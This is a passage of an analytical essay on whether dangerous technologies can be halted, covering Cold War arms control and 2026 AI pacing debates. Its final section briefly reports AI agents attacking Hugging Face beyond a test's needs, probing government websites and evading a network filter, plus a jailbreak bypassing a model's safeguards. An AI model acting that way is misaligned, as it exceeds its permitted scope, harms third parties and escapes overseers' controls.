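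Project Pluto, a pilotless missile with a nuclear ramjet, got further. In this type of engine, the missile's speed forces air through a hot reactor and out of the back. The missile would have flown close to the ground at about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on a series of targets and leaving radioactive exhaust behind it. In May 1964 engineers in Nevada successfully ran a full-scale version of the reactor at about 500 megawatts for some five minutes.

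The Pentagon cancelled Pluto that July, after spending about $260 million. Intercontinental missiles were quicker and cheaper, nobody could think of a safe place to fly Pluto, and some officials feared that the Soviet Union would build one in reply. This fear reversed the racing argument, since the American project would be causing the Soviet one. No such weapon appeared for more than fifty years. Then in 2018 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and in October 2025 Russian commanders claimed that it had flown 14,000 kilometres. Even so, it is hard to find any moment in the intervening half-century when the United States needed Pluto.

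### The cuts of 1991 and the test moratorium of 1985

A rival sometimes follows when one country acts first. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer. Gorbachev announced very similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty, far faster than negotiators had ever managed.

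Both governments had unusual reasons to want this. A failed coup in Moscow in August had shown how easily the Soviet Union might lose control of its smaller weapons, which were scattered across republics that were about to become independent. The American shells and missiles had lost their purpose, which was to stop a Soviet army in central Europe. If fired, most would have exploded in Germany or in countries that had just become friendly.

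There were no inspections, and the outcome was uneven. Outside observers estimate that Russia still has between one and two thousand shorter-range warheads, compared with about two hundred for the United States. Supporters of the racing argument can fairly cite that gap. But the main aim in 1991 was to get the weapons out of the other republics, and by mid-1992 all the short-range ones were back in Russia.

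Gorbachev had tried something similar six years earlier. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted tests to develop new warheads and check old ones, doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and suspected a trick because the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of its own tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he let a private group of American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

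Gorbachev's year-and-a-half halt to nuclear testing failed to change American policy, but it did the Soviet Union little military harm, because its tens of thousands of warheads still worked. In October 1991 he announced a new moratorium, and a year later Congress imposed one on the American government. His offer was nearly the same as before, but the United States now had less desire to test. A rival seems to follow an example mostly when it already has doubts about the weapon, which is a reason not to expect much from example alone.

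### When stopping is cheap

In most of these cases, the country that stopped had another way to protect itself. Nuclear weapons replaced biological weapons, and long-range missiles replaced both the nuclear-powered bomber and Pluto. The United States would also have had an alternative to the hydrogen bomb, if York was right that a stock of large fission bombs would have protected it for a time.

Ukraine is the obvious example of a country that gave up a weapon without having a substitute. It inherited well over a thousand long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent them all to Russia by 1996 in return for money, fuel and written assurances about its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The example is imperfect because Ukraine was not in a race and never had independent control over the launch of the missiles. Replacing those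 controls and maintaining the warheads would have been expensive and might have provoked an attack sooner. But a government facing a much stronger neighbour, with no ally bound to fight for it, is in a worse position to give up a weapon than the United States was in 1969.

Stopping is also safer when the country that stops could restart before its rival gained a decisive advantage. The United States kept its microbiologists and its defensive research after 1969, and a delay of months or even a few years would not have exposed it to conquest. If a technology gave the first country to build it a lasting lead within weeks, a stop could do permanent damage before anyone noticed that the rival had carried on. The models of racing described earlier often assume a lead like this, but none of the weapons in this section offered anything close to one.

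### The stops that nobody remembers

Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, but few have heard of Pluto, which was cancelled. This is a selection effect, meaning the cases we remember are not a fair sample of those that happened. A cancelled weapon leaves little behind to remind people of it, without the factories, crises and anniversaries that follow from one that is built.

If historians write more about finished projects than dropped ones, readers can greatly overestimate how often dangerous projects are finished. Suppose, as an invented example, that countries start 100 such projects, finish 40 and drop 60. If historians write about nine in ten of the finished projects but only one in ten of the dropped ones, their books will cover 36 finished projects and six dropped ones. A reader would conclude that 86% of projects are finished, when the true figure is 40%. Nobody has made a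 proper count, which would have to start with a list of projects that governments began rather than a list of famous weapons.

A long list of cancelled weapons would not by itself show that governments can give up weapons they want, because they mostly cancel ones that are expensive or work badly. But a cancelled weapon may look unwanted only in hindsight. Many Air Force officers in 1958 thought the nuclear bomber was essential. The United States also gave up biological weapons even though they worked.

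Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction. If Pasechnik and the others had not defected, histories of the Cold War might well describe 1969 as the start of a successful mutual renunciation and blame the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. Hidden programmes may also have continued under some other agreements that look successful.

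## Why did control of atomic weapons fail in 1946, and what made later treaties possible?

Fear of hidden programmes shaped the first attempt to control atomic weapons by agreement. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed a plan under which it would eventually give them up. The plan had failed by the end of the year. Later agreements did limit nuclear tests, missiles and missile defences. The fourth premise of the racing argument, that no verifiable agreement is available in time, has therefore been true in some years and false in others.

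### The plan for an atomic authority

In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare an American policy, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-in-command. He turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, with Robert Oppenheimer as their leading scientist. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

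The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this kind of denaturing is impossible, though people then believed it could be done.

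International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority could mine uranium, a country that opened its own mine would be breaking the agreement whatever it said the mine was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large head start in building bombs.

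*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that its plan would end the American monopoly sooner, because the authority would need American knowledge, but it expected the monopoly to disappear anyway. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right.

The plan was based partly on the consultants' belief that uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling every mine was no longer practical, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). If governments had adopted the plan, they would probably have had to redesign it within a decade.

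### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him. Baruch kept the authority from the earlier plan but changed much of the rest. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

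| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority, which also owns the mines | An international authority, but private firms mine and refine ore | National governments |
| When America gives up its bombs | In stages, once the authority exists | Late in the process, which begins with a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
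| What happens to a violator | Other countries get an early warning | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Punishment under its own national law |

Baruch's survey would have shown the Americans where Soviet uranium and atomic plants were before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the plan. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs and then had to trust the Soviet Union not to build any.

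On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan needed Soviet participation to work and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Baruch was to blame for the failure. According to Summerscales, Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Oppenheimer later called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". In 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why control failed, but he also criticised his own government for never approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

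Baruch's best-known change, removing the veto, probably mattered less than the argument about it suggests. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could threaten war with or without a Security Council vote. The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle.

Historians of Soviet policy give more weight to Stalin. Those Zaidi and Dafoe rely on think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He was set on having a Soviet bomb, opposed foreign inspectors and believed he could catch up. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his, so even this testimony leaves open how Stalin would have acted if he had believed the American government.

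American support was weak too. The army was shrinking, and many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years, so an arms race worried them little. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. They think Soviet motives were similar.

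They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They argue that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and that only a very different situation could have, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries were equally strong. This is persuasive, although they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. It means the fourth premise was true in 1946 because neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept the risks of its early stages, not because checking was impossible.

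The failure in 1946 also made a complete ban harder to check later. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 it and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000. Once a country has produced bomb material for years, inspectors can't be sure that it has declared all of it. The Soviet government conceded in 1955 that a state could evade inspection and make bombs in secret. Negotiators turned to narrower limits instead.

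### The trouble with inspectors

Stalin's objection to inspectors was an example of a more general problem. Inspectors checking a country for banned weapons may also learn things that would help a rival attack it, such as where to aim, what it lacks or how strong its defences are. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason governments so seldom limit arms. In a 1951 report, the CIA had already noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would reveal more American secrets.

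Coe and Vaynman first work out when two countries can manage without inspectors. In their model, one country promises not to build a weapon and the other watches it using only its own intelligence. The promise can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon before the next check, and τ is the chance that the other country detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two countries together compared with no deal. G is what the new weapon would gain the cheater, k is what the programme costs, and δ slightly discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

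In an invented example where S is 4, G is 12, k is 0.5, λ is 20% and δ is 0.95, the deal holds only if the other country has at least a 34% chance of detecting a secret programme. If its spies and satellites give it only a 20% chance, it needs inspectors. But if the weapon is so slow to build that λ is only 5%, cheating isn't worthwhile even when τ is zero. Battleships suited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because they were slow to build as well as large.

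Inspectors raise τ, but they also give the inspecting country information it could use in a war or an arms race. If the inspections needed to reach 34% would show that country how to defeat the other, it may do better to break the deal and attack. In that case, no level of inspection would be safe for both countries.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service both hid weapons and protected Saddam's life, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Britain had a less dramatic version of the same problem in the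 early 1930s, when it resisted inspections because they would have shown how poorly stocked its forces were. France might then have stopped relying on British help against Germany.

The theory explains these cases well, but it is hard to measure how severe the trade-off was without looking at whether the countries reached a deal. A government that wants more weapons can also say that inspectors are spies. Coe and Vaynman rely on internal documents to distinguish this motive from a real fear of spying, and these documents are much scarcer for the Soviet Union than for the United States or Britain.

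They suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by reporting only whether a country is complying. Better sensors also help, because they let one country monitor another from outside its borders. Later nuclear agreements relied heavily on these sensors.

### The test moratorium and the test ban

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their own tests and agreed to stop when negotiations opened on 31 October. Soviet scientists carried out two more tests in the first days of November. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors.

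The talks aimed at a permanent ban but stalled over underground explosions. Experts from both sides had agreed in Geneva in 1958 on a worldwide network of listening posts. New American data then suggested that small underground tests would be harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Americans and British wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded this as a cover for spying.

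In December 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States no longer felt bound by the moratorium but would give notice before testing. In the summer of 1961 Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume testing despite Andrei Sakharov's objections, and the Soviet Union tested on 1 September, two days after announcing the decision. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. Soviet scientists must have been preparing for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere over the Pacific until the following April. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

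Supporters of the racing argument can reasonably cite this case, because the side that prepared in secret gained several months. But the tests themselves were impossible to hide, and the delay did the United States little lasting harm because it had far more warheads and missiles. The danger in such a moratorium is that one side lets its test sites and teams decay while the other keeps them ready, but a government can keep its own ready without testing.

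After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments both wanted an agreement. The United States had reduced its demand to about seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They avoided the disagreement by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. No country had to admit inspectors, because each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, for example by sampling the air for debris, as the Americans had done in 1949.

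The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after 1963 than before. The treaty also supports Fermi and Rabi's view that countries could police a ban on the hydrogen bomb by watching for tests, though both superpowers already had the weapon by 1963.

### The 1972 limits

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their strategic missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two countries signed a similar agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. On the same day they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors per site.

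Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the difference. A missile silo is a large hole in the ground that takes many months to build, and by 1972 each side could count the other's silos from orbit. In both agreements, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

Satellite monitoring made a deal possible, but it is probably only part of the explanation, because Soviet leaders also needed terms they could accept. American satellites had already shown in 1961 that the Soviet Union did not lead in missiles, yet the freeze still failed three years later. The United States was far ahead in 1964, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. By 1972, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States.

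*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements usually serve several aims, and that the missile defence treaty attracted people who wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage. If neither side could block the other's missiles, neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. The United States also gave up little in return for limiting Soviet defences, because Congress was reluctant to pay for a large American system.

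Satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, and SALT I left MIRVs unlimited.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were carried on trucks that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" of any site linked to such missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American factories that made stealth aircraft and other secret equipment.

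After talks resumed in 1985, the Americans proposed a narrower method. Inspectors would permanently monitor a single Soviet missile factory, using a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet inspectors would monitor an American plant in return. Either side could still have hidden some missiles elsewhere, but both governments accepted that risk.

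Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, a total of 2,692 by 1991, while inspectors watched.

This case is the best evidence that careful design can weaken the trade-off. But the Soviet government had also changed. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records in which Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, so he had good reason to reach that conclusion. The same sensor probably would not have persuaded Stalin.

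The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. The special inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States had already left the missile defence treaty in 2002, because it wanted a defence against countries such as North Korea.

### A survey of arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked at a much wider range of attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if a few states broke the rules. An agreement that everyone signed and then ignored is a failure, while an unwritten understanding that held is a success. Their summary has 44 entries, which fall into these groups:

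| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 26 | Blinding lasers, nuclear weapons in space, the nuclear test bans |
| Partly successful | 3 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Worked for a time, then ended | 6 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, the interwar naval treaties |
| Failed | 6 | Bombing of undefended cities, submarine attacks on merchant ships |
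| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on concealed weapons |

Scharre and Lamberth think that whether an arms control agreement succeeds depends on how desirable and feasible it is. Desirability depends mostly on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. An agreement is most feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice, each can see whether the others are obeying, and only a few states need to agree. Complete bans have usually done better than rules about how to use a weapon, because a rule with exceptions tends to break down in war. Submarine crews, for example, could not easily warn a merchant ship and rescue its sailors without endangering themselves.

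They found that whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference to whether states kept it. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union not to deploy neutron bombs. Fear of retaliation in kind has mattered more than law.

The survey shows that arms control sometimes works, but 26 successes out of 44 is not the chance that governments could control a new and decisive weapon. Several of the successes concern things that few states wanted, such as weapons on the moon. The list also consists mostly of agreements that governments reached, so it omits failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan and Churchill's naval holiday. Scharre and Lamberth count the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", although one exception was the vast Soviet programme. They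 do not test their features statistically, so the survey shows which conditions often accompany success, not how much each one contributes.

### The end of New START

Scharre and Lamberth also listed the Soviet-American limits on long-range nuclear weapons, from SALT I to New START, as a success. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, which satellites could not do.

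Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes this suspension as following the collapse of the INF Treaty and of agreements on observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

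New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of Russia and the United States, without binding limits for the first time in decades. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

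Limits can outlast a treaty for a while. The SALT I freeze expired in 1977 and its successor, SALT II, never came into force, yet the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the agreed numbers until 1986. They could still count each other's launchers from space. Warheads are harder to count. The United States could put two more on many of its land-based missiles, and Russia could also add to its own. Without inspectors, neither could be sure how many the other had added.

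A replacement would also have to deal with China, which is quickly adding warheads. Trump has said he wants China in any new agreement, but China has refused to join while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. According to the Quincy Institute, the United States has approved a nuclear modernisation programme that will cost nearly $2 trillion, and Russia and China are also expanding their forces. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that governments now lack the fear of catastrophe that drove Cold War negotiators, and that this fear will be harder to revive the longer nuclear weapons go unused. War on the Rocks points out that tension alone need not prevent a deal, since governments have limited arms in bad times as well as good. In May 1972 Nixon signed the missile agreements in Moscow two weeks after ordering the mining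 of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

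## Who says that AI cannot be stopped, and what have they done?

President Trump called for a better nuclear treaty on the day New START expired, but he has refused to slow down AI. The United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", he told reporters on 26 September 2026 after three days of talks with Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two weeks earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, called for pacing AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. Amodei also thinks the United States cannot stop alone. Both men make the racing argument, but Trump uses it against any slowdown, while Amodei uses it against a halt, or a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States.

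### From 2015 to 2024

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first, and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The two men helped to found OpenAI that December. Musk's later lawsuit against the company made the email public.

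Altman predicted that someone would build AI and said who he hoped it would be. This is weaker than the racing argument. His rival, Google, was in the same country, so Congress could have restrained it along with everyone else, and he gave no reason why coming second to it would be dangerous.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a fuller argument for building a technology it considers dangerous. Lawfare quotes the company calling this a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The weak point is the assumption that AI is coming regardless, because a company that starts building it for this reason may make it come sooner. Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that being ahead "also accelerates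 the field", though he thinks a leading company can also push its rivals towards safer habits.

Anthropic did once hold back a model. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI had gone ahead, as the second premise predicts. But Anthropic had made no public offer that OpenAI could have matched, so this was a poor test of whether one company's restraint can lead others to do the same.

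By 2024, China was the rival in most versions of the argument. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive work. The precedent was awkward because the original project set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not seriously trying to build one.

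### The premises in 2026

Hardly anyone disputes that China is building advanced AI. In January 2026 Amodei ranked China second to the United States in AI and called it the country most likely to take the lead, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, adds that only the United States and China have well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI, and that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It also reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial models, including some from DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

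It is less clear what China is building. Anthropic describes Beijing's "AI+" policy as a push to use AI throughout the economy and the state. A government could want that badly without trying to be first to superintelligence. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects the contest to continue. But many of the models that make racing look rational assume a lasting prize for the winner.

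In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei accepted the second premise, that the rival will go on whatever we do. Opponents of AI laws often say that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, and he called this "absolutely correct". In September 2026, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, as still developing models while Americans debated the pace of development. But nobody had offered those companies anything in return for slowing down.

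Anthropic's own account of how China keeps up also weakens the premise. The company says Chinese laboratories stay close partly by smuggling American chips and partly by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If American models improved more slowly, laboratories that train on them would have less to learn, so China might keep building, but more slowly.

Anthropic also makes the most detailed case that coming second would be dangerous. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that limit. A government could also field a new military capability within weeks. Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese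 state could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and that month Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. The example shows that a few months of early access are valuable for defence as well as attack, but not that a country a few months behind would be at the leader's mercy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

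American officials leave these questions out. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. If they mean this literally, they value winning so much that hardly any risk of catastrophe would justify slowing down.

Anthropic worries more than Trump does about the danger of both sides building AI. It fears that companies in a close race would release models with less testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also gives up safety when a rival is close behind. Anthropic concludes that the United States should get further ahead, and thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that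 a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe, though he admitted that the plan might prove futile.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test is good evidence that the DeepSeek model's safeguards were weak, but weaker evidence of how carefully Beijing would treat a system that threatened its own control.

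On the fourth premise, that no checkable agreement is available in time, there are at least two separate objections to a deal, one about verification and one about terms. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI risk, expects a disaster with a death toll to push Trump and Xi into talks. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no technology yet exists to verify with confidence that China has stopped. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Germany refused Churchill's proposed naval holiday partly because the deal would have kept it behind Britain.

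The columnist Marc Thiessen argued against a "nuclear-style freeze" on AI in the Washington Post in September 2026. The nuclear freeze that American campaigners demanded in the 1980s would have bound both superpowers and required verification. Opponents of that kind of freeze therefore have to show that a mutual halt is unworkable or undesirable, not just that America should not stop alone.

### What Amodei proposes

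In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind since the summer. AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test that did not require the attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing. He had seen little sense in the pauses proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

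His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

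The New Indian Express describes four levels within the third step, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the SALT agreements. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside American companies could solve this problem in the United States, but evaluators could work in China only with China's consent.

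The newspaper also places Amodei's essay in Subversion, one of the four "worlds" of Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. It says the way out in that model is for the country behind to become more afraid of catastrophe, which cutting off its chips does not achieve. That is a fair criticism of chip controls as a route to a mutual pause, but Amodei mainly wants them to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports him arguing that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and chip controls might help prevent that even if they gave China no reason to stop.

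In the second essay, from November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is the racing argument, and the other two would still apply if China stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, his opposition to a pause does not depend on fear of China.

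### What the companies did

Companies had already written the racing argument into their safety rules. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The framework also requires OpenAI to confirm that the danger has changed and to announce the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

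If every company makes its caution depend on its rivals, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic's February rule also fits poorly with Amodei's promise in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't mention a lead as a condition, but under the new rule Anthropic would pause only if it had one.

Even so, both companies paused some of their work within months. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In July, employees had called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei later adopted. The Hugging Face attack also became public in July.

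| Company | What stopped | How long | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted the run |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations by outsiders, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September |
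| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident of added safeguards | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios give the dates of the August pauses, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report attributed the pause to a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

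When one company paused, its rivals did not hold back their products. During OpenAI's August pauses, Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.6, as 9to5Mac reported, and DeepSeek released a test model, according to Bloomberg. Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, within days of the September pause. These releases are weak evidence that rivals sped up to exploit the pauses, because their developers must have begun the work long before.

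The August pauses did OpenAI no obvious harm either. After Amodei's essay appeared, Alberto still judged, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. A leading company can apparently pause for a few weeks without losing its lead. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show whether it could also take the extra year or two that Amodei wants and stay ahead.

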